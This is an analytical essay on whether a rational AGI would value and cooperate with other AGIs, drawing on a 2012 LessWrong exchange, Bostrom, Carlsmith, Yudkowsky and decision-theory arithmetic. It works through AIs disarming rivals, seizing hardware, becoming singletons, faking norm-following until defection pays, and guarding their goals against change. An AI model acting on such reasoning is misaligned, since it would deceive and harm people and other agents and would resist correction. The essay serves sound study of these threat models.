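# Whether a rational AI would value other AGIs and cooperate with them

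## The claim and the two reasons against it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The AGIs discussed here also pursue goals of their own. If people build one such system, they will very likely build several, and those systems will have to deal with each other. An AGI could buy computing time from another, share research with it, or build new AGIs to help with its work. It could also treat the others as the gravest danger it faces, since few other things could match it.

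According to an argument developed in an online discussion in 2012, an AGI can value other AGIs and cooperate with them, but it will usually prioritize making sure that they cannot hurt it or get in its way.

### The vocabulary

In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much the agent wants it, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose an AI runs a delivery service and its utility is the number of parcels that arrive. One route delivers 80 parcels for certain. Another delivers 100 with probability 0.7 and 50 otherwise, for an average of 85, so a rational agent takes the riskier route.

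Rationality in this sense does not limit what an agent wants. An agent could rationally maximize the number of cured patients or the number of bomb craters. So whether a rational AI would value other AGIs depends on its goals and circumstances.

An agent's final values are the things it wants for their own sake. Its instrumental values are the things it wants because they help it get something else. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used in the case he put to the economist Bryan Caplan on the economics site Econlib (2016). This imaginary machine's only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Steel and electricity have only instrumental value to it, and it would give up any amount of either for more paperclips. Another AGI could also have instrumental value to it, for example if that AGI were good at running a wire mill.

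An unfriendly AI is one whose goals would be disastrous for others, including other AIs, if it pursued them with enough power. It need not be malicious. A paperclip maximiser counts as unfriendly because almost everything others care about contains material it could turn into paperclips. A singleton, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a single agent or unified body whose control no rival can challenge. A world government that nobody could overthrow and an AI that had disarmed every competitor would both be singletons.

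### The exchange of 2012

The discussion grew out of a dispute over the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that wanted the first AGI to be "Friendly", meaning safe and beneficial by design. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. His first objection was that an AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous even if its builders had set it to maximise a supposedly Friendly utility function. He thought that AIs built as tools, which answer questions and leave the acting to people, would be safer than agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, one of the replies, agreed that Friendliness is hard but argued that a world which does not try for it will almost certainly get an unfriendly AI.

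On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, readers took up the same objection and went on to discuss the least a Friendly AI would need to do. One reader would have been content with an AI that removed threats to humanity's survival and otherwise left people alone until everybody's considered wishes agreed on something more. Another thought that so modest an AI could not last. This reader argued that once people have built one AGI, they will quickly reuse the knowledge to build more, and sooner or later somebody will build one with goals that the first AI's makers never agreed to. The first AI must then either step in or accept that it will have little say over the future. The reader concluded that any AGI must become a singleton to last.

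A sceptic replied that if "Friendly" only means "safe", then many things, such as rocks, are Friendly without ruling anything. The proponent conceded this point about the word and restated the claim so that it no longer depended on friendliness. The new claim was that any AGI, friendly or not, that does not prevent another from arising will have to keep fighting indefinitely and will eventually lose.

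At this point somebody asked the question in its general form. Did the proponent mean that an AGI with any values at all is incapable of valuing the existence of other AGIs, or only that such an AGI is too unlikely to bother with? The proponent accepted neither. An AGI can certainly value other AGIs, create them, trade with them and cooperate with them, the answer ran, but there are two circumstances in which all of this takes second place. Together with the earlier claim about singletons, they make up the argument:

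1. An unfriendly AI threatens other AIs as much as it threatens people. An AI will therefore keep others from gaining dangerous power unless it is very sure of their current and future goals.
2. An AI that wants the universe to be one particular way will try to stop whatever interferes with that. The foremost danger to it comes from AIs made in the same way but with different goals.
3. An AGI that lets other AGIs rise must fight constantly, for its life and for its goals, and will eventually lose. A singleton is therefore the stable outcome.

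In the thread, "second place" shifts between two meanings. On the weaker reading, an AI cooperates freely unless doing so would strengthen a potential enemy, in which case it puts its own safety first. Many firms and states behave roughly this way. On the stronger reading, an AI will not tolerate any other AI of comparable power, so it can cooperate only with AGIs it could crush. The proponent leaned towards the stronger reading, and thought it natural for the first powerful AGI to make itself a singleton as a precaution, unless it had specific values against doing so.

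The questioner then tried to restate the matter without the words "AI" and "intelligence", which had begun to confuse both sides. The better an agent is at shaping its surroundings, the less likely anything that obstructs it is to survive. The more power a thing has over its surroundings, the more likely it is to be an obstruction. The better an agent is at getting what it values, the more likely those things are to exist. These claims apply to pie as well as to AGIs, but pie has no power to obstruct anyone. Another AGI may be both something the agent values and an obstruction, in which case the agent's greater power makes that AGI more likely to exist for the first reason and less likely for the second.

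The proponent agreed, which narrows the claim considerably. Nobody could predict how an AI would treat the others without knowing its exact values and theirs, even if they knew how powerful each AI was and how powerful each believed the others to be. An AI that wants as many distinct minds as possible is the obvious difficult case. The questioner also wondered whether becoming a singleton might take too many resources or go against the AI's own values. The proponent said both were possible, since the analysis held only with all else equal. The proponent doubted that the resources required would stop an AI capable of becoming a singleton, but admitted that this doubt might come from a habit of always picturing such an AI as an adversary. An AI's values might still restrain it. For example, an AI with a rule against striking aliens first might follow that rule until an alien paperclip maximiser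 had consumed Jupiter.

So the claim is a presumption about AIs in general, which particular values or disadvantages can overturn. Its strength depends on the premises, each of which relies on unstated assumptions.

### What each premise needs

The fear of unfriendly AI rests on the assumption that an AI dangerous to people would be dangerous to other AIs too. An AI that would dismantle a city for its steel, for example, would also dismantle a data centre. This is plausible if the AI's goals are indifferent to everybody. It is less plausible if the two AIs have much the same goals, perhaps because one company trained both, or if an AI's goals are bad for people in particular and leave other machines alone. In those cases, an AI can be catastrophic for humanity and still be tolerable to another AI.

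The larger gap in the argument is that being unsure of another AI's goals is not by itself a reason to act against it. Caplan made a similar point on Econlib about the danger of AI to people. He thought it was a flimsy reason to worry that AIs are not "automatically nice", since no creature or group is, humans included. He wrote that Yudkowsky's conclusion required a non-trivial chance that AIs would be dangerously un-nice. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter. Caplan did find such a chance plausible, but only because governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, and this frightened him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

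The same correction applies between AIs. Let p be the probability that another AI will turn out both hostile and strong enough to do harm, let L be the loss if it does, and let C be the total expected loss from suppressing it now, including forgone trade and the risk that the attempt starts a fight. If suppression works, it is worthwhile only when p × L is greater than C. If L is 1,000 units, the break-even probability is 2% when C is 20 and 20% when C is 200. Requiring an AI to be "very sure" of its neighbours therefore makes sense when L is much larger than C, but less so as C rises. Prevention must also be possible, and an AI cannot keep an equal from becoming powerful because the equal is powerful already.

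The premise about rival goals depends heavily on what kind of goal an AI has. An AI that wants one firm's accounts to balance has no conflict with an AI that wants another firm's accounts to balance. An AI that wants all available matter to be paperclips conflicts with everyone else's goals. The premise concerns the second kind of goal, which covers the whole universe and leaves nothing for anyone else. It also requires the two AIs to have incompatible goals, not just different ones, and roughly similar ability. Floods and meteorites can interfere with an AI's plans too, but a rival of similar ability can study its defences and look for gaps.

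The premise also depends on what "stop" means. The questioner accepted it on the understanding that an AI might stop an interfering agent by destroying it, altering its goals, securing its reliable cooperation, or in some other way. If a binding agreement counts as stopping the interference, the premise can be true while the two AIs live at peace. The conclusion that cooperation comes second therefore needs a further argument that an AI would do better by defeating its rival than by making a deal with it.

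Readers had already debated this step in the same thread, using people instead of machines. They imagined two teams, each building an AI to carry out its own moral views and each tempted to sabotage the other. One reader argued that the teams should commit to a compromise. Another replied that a compromise can be better than total defeat and still much worse than total victory. A further reply agreed, but added that total defeat is correspondingly worse than a compromise. Neither remark settles the question, because the answer also depends on the odds of winning and the losses from fighting, and no one in the thread gave figures for either.

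The singleton premise is a prediction about a long series of contests, and simple arithmetic supports its "eventually". If an AGI has a 1% chance of losing each challenge, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 challenges and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If the challenges never stop, any fixed risk, however small, ends in defeat, but a risk that falls quickly enough may not. If the AGI grew stronger with each victory, so that its chance of losing halved every time, it would have about a 98% chance of surviving an endless series that began with the same 1% risk.

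The premise also requires that new challengers keep arriving, that they want to fight, and that one defeat be final. An AGI must also be able to become a singleton and remain one. The proponent said this would involve watching everywhere and keeping every other AI permanently weaker, which would restrict much of the good those AIs might do. Whether one dominant AI is the stable outcome depends as much on attack, defence and surveillance as on goals.

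This premise also depends on the other two, although the numbered list doesn't show it. AGIs with compatible goals and good knowledge of each other have no evident reason to fight constantly, so the fighting has to come from the rivalry or the fear. The other two premises don't depend on this one, because an AI could still have good reason to be wary of a rival or a stranger even if singletons turned out to be unnecessary or impossible.

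Rivalry and fear can also occur separately, and rivalry is the simpler case. Two AIs that know each other's goals, and know that those goals conflict, only have to work out whether fighting or bargaining serves them better. When there is fear, each must also guess what the other's goals are and what they will become after the other rewrites its own code. These doubts are secondary if AIs with openly opposed goals would fight anyway, but if such AIs would bargain, the doubts may be the main obstacle to cooperation. The discussion below therefore starts with known disagreement, although it was the second reason given in the original exchange.

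## What it means for an AI to value another AI's existence

In the 2012 exchange, "valuing" another AGI covered at least four attitudes, and an AI can have any one of them without the others. Suppose there are two AGIs, A and B. B wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible and has its own data centre for the purpose.

A might want B to exist for its own sake. Suppose A wants the world to contain a specimen of every AGI design. It could store B's code, run it for an hour a year and use B's data centre for other specimens. B would still exist, but it would compute hardly any digits and have no power over anything.

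An AI, A, might value another AI, B, only as a means to something else. If B is good at designing chips, A will keep B running and may even give it computing time in exchange. Once another chip designer can do the same work with fewer resources, A has no further reason to keep B.

A might care about what B wants. This could lead A to shut B down, even though it sounds like the kindest attitude. B values its own survival only because surviving helps it produce digits of pi. If A has a faster program for computing pi, A serves B's wishes best by running that program on B's machines in place of B.

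Or A might want B to keep its power and independence, perhaps because A has a rule against touching other agents' property. A might then leave B's data centre and defences alone even if it found pi pointless, had no use for B and wished nobody had built it.

These attitudes can overlap. A state that arms a weak neighbour as a buffer against a strong one values the weak neighbour's independence, but only as a means. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish being a moral patient, whose welfare counts morally, from being morally valuable. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, which draws on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, notes that a being can be either without the other. For example, it might be wrong to torment an AI even if its existence did not make the world better.

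The claim that an AI's safety comes before its regard for other AGIs applies mainly to their independence. After disarming B, the archivist could still have its specimen, the chip buyer could still have its chips, and an AI that cares about B's wishes could still compute pi. Only an AI that wants B to remain able to defend itself has to accept some danger from B.

### An AI that wants as many minds as possible

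The 2012 questioner offered a seemingly clear counterexample to the claim, an AI whose only final value is that the universe should contain as many distinct intelligences as possible. This AI would presumably put valuing and creating other AIs first. The reply was that it could probably do better by destroying any other AIs that came along and filling the universe with low-level minds that differ slightly from one another.

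An AI that values only the number of distinct minds could have reason to destroy a rival AGI. Suppose a mind of capability c needs c² units of computing, and the AI has a million units. It can run a million minds of capability 1 or 100 minds of capability 100, so it will choose the million. It can easily make them all different, since 40 features that can each be present or absent give about 1.1 trillion combinations. A rival AGI of capability 300 uses 90,000 units, so destroying it would remove one mind and make room for 90,000 minds of capability 1.

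Changing the goal to favour capable minds doesn't obviously save the rival. If each mind counts in proportion to its capability, the million weak minds still have the higher total, 1,000,000 to 10,000. If each counts as the cube of its capability, the best use of the million units is one enormous mind of capability 1,000, which conflicts with the aim of having "as many as possible". If only minds of capability 100 or more count, the AI will build minds that just qualify, and can fit nine of them into the space its rival occupies. To protect the rival, the goal would have to include a rule against destroying existing minds, and even then the AI could lock the rival up.

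Goals that sound generous often have trivial solutions like this. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* recalled Yudkowsky's criticism of another AI researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would do science and create art. Science does help, since a law of nature sums up many observations in a few symbols. But the AI could do far better by building helpers that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random at first and then compress to almost nothing, so the AI would have no need for science.

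The 2012 reply has a weakness, because feeble minds are easy to destroy. *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a paperclip maximiser should also invest in flexible intelligence to protect its paperclips, which can't respond to unexpected threats. Signals can't travel faster than light, so minds in distant places would have to act without waiting for orders, and they would do better if they adapted to local conditions. The essay concludes that an AI pursuing almost any goal over a large enough region would create many distinct, capable individuals.

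If this is right, an AI that wants many minds would need strong guards as well as large numbers of weak minds. But the guards would share its goal, so this is no reason to spare a capable AGI with a different goal. The AI also wouldn't have to care how its guards feel. One commenter on the essay would rather have an empty universe than one full of constantly anxious minds guarding paperclips.

### Power and interference

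The questioner stated that an agent's power endangers whatever obstructs it and protects whatever it values, and that powerful things are more likely to be obstructions. Suppose an AGI, A, values the existence of another AGI, B, at 10 units, but B's interference reduces that value by 4. A gains 6 units on balance, so the more capable A is, the safer B is. If B then acquires more machines and its interference grows to 25 units, A loses 15 on balance, and A's capability becomes a danger to B. Greater power makes A better at acting on the balance, but it doesn't determine whether the balance is positive or negative.

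A could also weaken B instead of destroying it or leaving it as it is. If A can take away B's extra machines using few resources, its gain returns to 6, which is better than losing 15 by leaving B as it is or getting zero by destroying it. An AI that sincerely values another's existence can therefore have a good reason to keep it weak.

Powerful things are more likely to interfere, but this is only a tendency. A powerful B that wants much the same things as A may help more than it hinders. Interference also depends on their relative strength, so an AGI that could ruin A today might be a minor nuisance once A has grown stronger. If there are several AGIs, A must also consider whether the others will fight among themselves or join forces against it.

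### Whether rationality could require it

Power alone doesn't settle how A treats the others, so much depends on what A values. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an AI would not have to value other minds, however intelligent it was. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Under this thesis, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach.

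Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception gives an AI a reason to value others.

Nick Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, someone could say that a fully rational AI would recognise the moral worth of other minds. Even if that were true, a brilliant planner could lack this kind of rationality, and its rivals would still have to deal with it. The rational agents discussed here only have to choose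 well given their goals, so Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies to them directly.

If David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire, an AI could not come to care about other minds just by discovering some fact about them. Bostrom pointed out that the orthogonality thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have other desires strong enough to override whatever the discovery made it feel, or it might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming the relevant belief. *The Superwisdom Thesis* claims that an intelligence able to recognise elegance would find people valuable. A commenter replied that a superintelligence could recognise elegance perfectly well without valuing anything for being elegant.

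Part of this defence depends on what kind of goals an AI has. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, observed that he answers critics by saying that final goals could be stable and overwhelming. The case is less clear for an AI whose goals shift as it learns, as people's often do. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents can exist with essentially any goals. He argued this for both idealised mathematical agents and physically possible ones.

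The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. It allows equally for an AI that cherishes every other mind and an AI that counts grains of sand, although Bostrom thought simpler goals would probably be easier to build in. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* accepts that the thesis is logically possible, but calls it "almost certainly wrong" as a prediction about superintelligences descended from today's language models. It argues that such systems will carry the deep structure of human values. That may be true, but it would result from how people made those systems, and a rational AI made in some other way might not have such values.

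Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggested that almost all failures to give AIs the intended goals might push them in the same direction. Unfriendly AIs from different makers could then have much the same goals and little to fight about. He offered this as a possibility that nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to rule out.

### From useful cooperation to valued cooperation

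Around 2010 the AI researcher Mark Waser argued against the view that an AI's intelligence is unrelated to its attitude to others. He claimed that a sufficiently wise AI would adopt universal cooperation as a goal, and that friendly AI was therefore more or less inevitable. His evidence came from evolution and human history, where he saw cooperation increase with intelligence. The reasoning is appealing because cooperation helps with almost any goal, and a wise agent will notice that it can usually do more with others than alone.

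It is difficult to get from the claim that cooperation is usually beneficial to the claim that it is valuable in itself. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarizes a talk in which Joshua Fox distinguished two kinds of benevolence. Instrumental benevolence depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward the agent, while axiomatic benevolence is one of the agent's basic goals. Fox argued that superintelligence guarantees neither, and that people may be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligence.

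Suppose an AGI, A, expects to deal with other AGIs 100 times. In 99 cases, A earns 10 units by cooperating and nothing by cheating. In the remaining case, it would earn 10 by cooperating but could get away with cheating and earn 5,000. If A values cooperation only as a means, it cooperates 99 times, cheats once and ends up with 5,990 units. If it values cooperation for its own sake strongly enough, it cooperates every time and ends up with 1,000. Judged by its original goals, A would be 4,990 units worse off if it adopted cooperation as a final value. A has a reason to cooperate in the 99 cases where cooperating earns more, but that doesn't give it a reason to change what it wants.

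The two versions of A would also behave identically until the exceptional case arrived, so the others couldn't tell from a long record of cooperation which one they were dealing with. Bostrom gave the same warning about AIs that behave well towards people for instrumental reasons. If such an AI's goal were to compute digits of pi, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to compute more of them by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

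Waser could reply, correctly, that people often start cooperating for the rewards and end up caring about their partners. But an AI with settled goals has a reason to prevent this, because if its final goals change, its future self will stop working towards what it wants now. Bostrom noted several exceptions, such as an AI that already wants to become compassionate, or one that changes its goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. Similarly, people decide to have a child expecting that they will come to love the child for its own sake. Each of these changes depends on something more specific than the fact that cooperation is usually beneficial.

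Greater knowledge could weaken some of the reasons for cooperating. People who don't know whether they will be strong or weak have a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak, but that reason may disappear once they learn that they are strong. In his paper on the cosmic host, Bostrom made this point about a later, better-informed humanity, which might lose its prudential reasons for following moral norms. The same could happen to an AI as it learned more about its rivals, which is the opposite of what Waser expected.

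Nor would a useful policy of cooperation have to be universal. Two AGIs could cooperate very successfully in robbing a third.

Waser's historical evidence may still help explain where cooperative values come from. Evolution gave people feelings of friendship and fairness, so they don't have to calculate the advantage of cooperating each time. An AI shaped by similar pressures might acquire something like these feelings. Commenting on *Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024), an essay about how to treat agents with different values, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that an AI could be capable enough to invent technology and improve itself while still having a stable preference for following norms, and gave humans as an example. But he warned that an AI that cares only about the distant future can keep up a reputation for following norms and break them whenever it can get away with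 it. Other things being equal, he expected that AI to get more of the future it wants than one that prefers to follow norms.

### Niceness and its limits

Byrnes's two AIs differ in how they treat others, which is also the subject of the essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He wanted to know what separates decent people from "Clippy", a nickname for the paperclip maximiser. Preferring better things than paperclips is not enough, because an AI that wanted as much pleasure as possible could also have a reason to kill everyone, since it could turn their bodies into something that produced pleasure more efficiently. In his view, Clippy lacks niceness, which he described as a direct responsiveness to the preferences of the agents one deals with. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons can outweigh it.

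Being nice to aliens is different from valuing their existence. An AI that wants a universe full of minds has a reason to create more aliens, and perhaps to replace the present ones with more, smaller ones. A nice AI considers what the present ones want. It doesn't have to adopt everyone else's preferences as its own. Carlsmith rejected that view partly because he saw no reason to satisfy sadists' preferences.

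He also thought that niceness involves leaving others room to live as they choose, even when one dislikes their choices. He imagined a group of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money on filling their garages with paperclips. An agent that wants the whole world to be as good as possible would always object to this, because the garages could hold something better, even though the neighbours have no grounds for complaint by ordinary liberal standards. Other AGIs would have reason to worry about an AGI like this, however admirable its idea of "better" may be.

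Carlsmith makes the example harder by supposing that this group gradually comes to own most of the universe without breaking any rules. Everyone else keeps a large and secure share, but most matter ends up as paperclips. He considers this a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from killing people and taking their things. An AI could reasonably refuse to attack the paperclip lovers while competing with them for unclaimed galaxies.

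Respecting other agents' territory raises a problem much like that of counting minds. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that somebody could make huge numbers of the simplest entity that qualifies for protection and claim a share of space for each. Any rule about whom to respect therefore needs criteria for which beings count and how much each may claim, and Carlsmith did not say he had settled this.

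The writer Wei Dai raised a different objection in the same discussion, arguing that someone who isn't yet sure what is right should hold on to power, because they can give it to AIs with different values later but may be unable to get it back. Carlsmith agreed that this matters but replied that the programmers of the first powerful AI could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity. The objection has some force between AGIs, since even an AI that sincerely cares what another AI wants could deny the other independence for as long as it remained unsure what is right.

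Yudkowsky thinks that niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs won't have it by default in any form people would like. Carlsmith answered "maybe so", but pointed to the practical advantages of tolerance, such as saving the resources that conflict would waste. These advantages are greatest when agents have roughly comparable power, which he thought could be the case at crucial stages of AGI development. At those stages, even an AI with no niceness would have to work out whether it could gain more by trading with another AGI or by taking the other's resources.

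## When trade with another AI beats taking its resources

An AI that cares nothing for other AIs can still gain from trading with them, even if it does every kind of work better than they do. The economist David Ricardo explained why in the early nineteenth century with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that each party should make the things that require it to give up the least production of other things, and trade for the rest.

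### What a stronger AI gains from a weaker one

Suppose AI A can make 10 chip designs or 10 mathematical proofs in a day, or any mixture of the two, while AI B can make 2 designs or 8 proofs. A is better at both, but it gives up one design for each proof it makes, while B gives up only a quarter of a design. Both AIs therefore gain if B makes proofs and trades them to A for anything between a quarter of a design and one design each.

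Suppose A and B trade one design for two proofs, and each wants 4 proofs a day. Working alone, A would end the day with 6 designs and 4 proofs. If it makes only designs and trades 2 of them for 4 of B's proofs, it ends with 8 designs and 4 proofs. Working alone, B would end with 1 design and 4 proofs. If it writes only proofs and trades half of them to A, it ends with 2 designs and 4 proofs. By trading, A gains 2 designs a day and B gains 1, although neither works any faster.

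These gains arise because the two AIs give up different numbers of designs to make a proof, not because one AI is stronger. If B could make 8 designs or 8 proofs, each AI would give up one design per proof, and neither would gain by specialising. Two AGIs that one company had trained on nearly the same data might be close to this position.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that B earns enough to keep running, either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory identifies who should do which task to maximise output, not whether everyone earns enough. At half a design per proof, B's daily output is worth 4 designs. If the electricity for its data centre costs 5 designs' worth a day, B has to shut down even though nobody has attacked it.

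### Taking the hardware instead

Ricardo compared trading with not trading. A could also seize B's data centre and run a copy of itself there. Suppose the captured hardware would give A 6 designs a day, and the attempt has a 0.9 probability of success. Whether or not it succeeds, A loses the equivalent of 1,000 designs and the trade with B ends. Suppose also that the copy would keep working for A, though whether it would is a separate question.

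Over T days, seizure yields 0.9 × 6 × T − 1,000 designs on average, and trade yields 2 × T. Trade yields more when T is below 1,000 ÷ (5.4 − 2), or about 294 days. Over 100 days, trade brings A 200 designs, while seizure leaves it 460 worse off. Over ten years, trade brings 7,300 and seizure about 18,700.

Patience favors attack over trade here, although people tend to think of robbery as short-sighted. A uses resources on the attack only once, then benefits from the hardware for as long as it lasts. An AI that expects to run for a million years, and cares as much about late designs as early ones, can therefore gain even from an attack that uses a great deal of resources. An impatient AI may prefer to trade. If A valued each day's output 1% less than the previous day's, its whole future would be worth about as much to it as 100 days at full value, well short of 294.

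Seizure would also reduce total output. With trade, the two AIs together make 10 designs and 8 proofs a day. After a successful seizure, A could still make 8 proofs a day, but then it could make only 8 designs. A would own all of that output, though, so it may not choose trade even if trade produces the most overall.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a more lopsided example. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the AI buys a video for two hamburgers, it spends 10 joules instead of 20. But it could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one. Assuming that the person can make 100 videos a day and the universe lasts only one day, the essay concludes that the AI would try to seize the person's energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, and at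 worse odds if the universe lasted longer.

This claim is too strong because it ignores the trade the AI gives up by trying to take the resources. Buying 100 videos saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 more videos. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least one in 1,000, even if it uses no resources. A longer time horizon doesn't lower that threshold, because the value of the lost trade grows as fast as the gain from success. Likewise, A should never attack B with less than a one-in-three chance of success, however long A expects to last.

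Other changes could also make A wait longer or give up the idea. Each row below changes one figure in the original example.

| Change | Seizure beats trade after |
|---|---|
| None | 294 days |
| Fighting damages the hardware, which then yields 4 designs a day | 625 days |
| The chance of success is 0.5 | 1,000 days |
| The attack costs 10,000 designs | 2,941 days |
| Trade with B is worth 6 designs a day | never |

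A one-off loss, however large, only delays the point at which seizure becomes better than trade, but a continuing loss can prevent that point from ever arriving. If guarding the captured data centre used up 4 designs a day, A's expected gain from the centre would be 1.8 designs a day, less than it gets from trade.

Distance increases the resources that conquest requires but has little effect on trade in information. If A and B were in different star systems, B could send A a proof by radio, but A would have to send a fleet to seize B's machines.

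The last row of the table covers skills and knowledge that A can't copy. If destroying B would also destroy these, A would lose its only source of them, and a copy of A running on B's machines would only do more of what A can already do.

### An agent that takes whatever it can use

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

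The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, an agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, such as energy or technology, and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of all the regions, and it follows whichever feasible plan makes that sum largest. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that produces more resources than it uses, as solar panels do once they have generated more energy than it took to make them.

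The main theorem shows that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and taking resources from it would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan includes taking resources from that region. Another theorem shows that an agent that cares somewhat about the region still takes resources if the benefit elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

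Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves that spot permanently disordered. It can also spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the east contains four 0s, the west contains any four bits, and the agent cares only about the east. If it burns the four western bits, it can flip all four eastern ones and score 4. If it leaves the west alone, it must burn two eastern bits to flip the other two, and it scores only 2, so it burns the western bits. An agent would do the same if the state of the west could change its score by at most 1. If the agent cared a lot about the west, it would set many western bits to 1 and burn the rest, which might be no better for anyone living there who preferred a different pattern.

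Trade is one more way for this agent to get resources from a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that rational agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than force or other means would. They used this to answer Waser's claim that cooperation is useful to any intelligent agent. They consider the claim reasonable for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, since trade may then be the easiest way to get what people have. But they think it no longer holds once the machine can gain far more than trade offers by doing something nobody can prevent, such as replacing the biosphere with robotic laboratories.

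The model is less informative about two AGIs, because only one agent in it makes choices. A second AGI could appear only as part of a region, and the first would already need a way to predict how that region would react. Benson-Tilsen and Soares left competition between similarly powerful agents for future work. In their model, extra resources never harm the agent, whereas an AGI that suddenly doubled its hardware might alarm its neighbours into attacking it. The agent also has no reason to prefer early gains, because only the final state counts, and this patience favours seizure.

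Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assessed the broader idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He concluded that it is at least partly true but might be of limited use for prediction. The example of A and B suggests one reason for caution. Almost any AI could use another data centre, but whether it tries to take one depends on what it would lose in the attempt and how likely it is to succeed.

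### Horses, sunlight and property

In 2024 Yudkowsky made a similar argument about people in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argued that superintelligences would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. For a superintelligence able to collect all the Sun's light, sparing Earth's share would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford this, but he won't do it for a purpose that doesn't interest him.

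People could trade goods for their sunlight only if they could use it to make more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could make with it. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if they could. He accepted comparative advantage, and gave an example in which two countries both save labour by trading hot dogs and buns. But he compared people's hope of trading for sunlight to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the biscuit, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. When both parties are AIs, A can often get more from the same resources by giving them to a copy of itself than by trading with the other AI.

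He also argued that comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. After cars arrived, a horse's work was not always worth its hay, and owners sent horses to the glue factory. Similarly, Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than Native American land.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees that these parties were unprotected but gives a different explanation. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal could each refuse to trade and live on what they made themselves, but horses had no such choice. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted the Portuguese to do the work at which they were relatively best, but their welfare would have depended on what he wanted. The theory applies only to parties that own themselves, so horses are not a counterexample to it. I think this correction is fair,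 but it doesn't make B any safer, because B is then protected by its ability to refuse, which has to come from something other than trade.

The economist Noah Smith (2024) made a more hopeful argument about jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He imagined a quantity of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer. A human doctor produces only $200, but it still makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, because the computing power produces more as an engineer. The argument works because computing power is limited and people don't run on it. But people and AIs both need energy, and the owners of AIs could bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. When Smith republished the article in 2026, he stressed that good jobs for people were only a possibility, and favoured some limit on the land and energy that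 data centres use.

Smith's argument gives A more reason to spare people than to spare other AIs. A human brain can't run a copy of A, so A gains no computing power by getting rid of a doctor. But B's processors probably can run a copy of A, so taking them would give A the computing power it lacks to write its own proofs.

Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would be content with what they had. If A wanted only 8 designs and 4 proofs a day, trade would already provide them, and A would have no use for B's data centre. But companies make more money from AIs that persist with difficult problems, and he expected companies to keep building them. He added that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build an ambitious one to do its work.

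Other replies rely on law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell and mainly need neighbours who respect property, whatever else those neighbours value. Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves.

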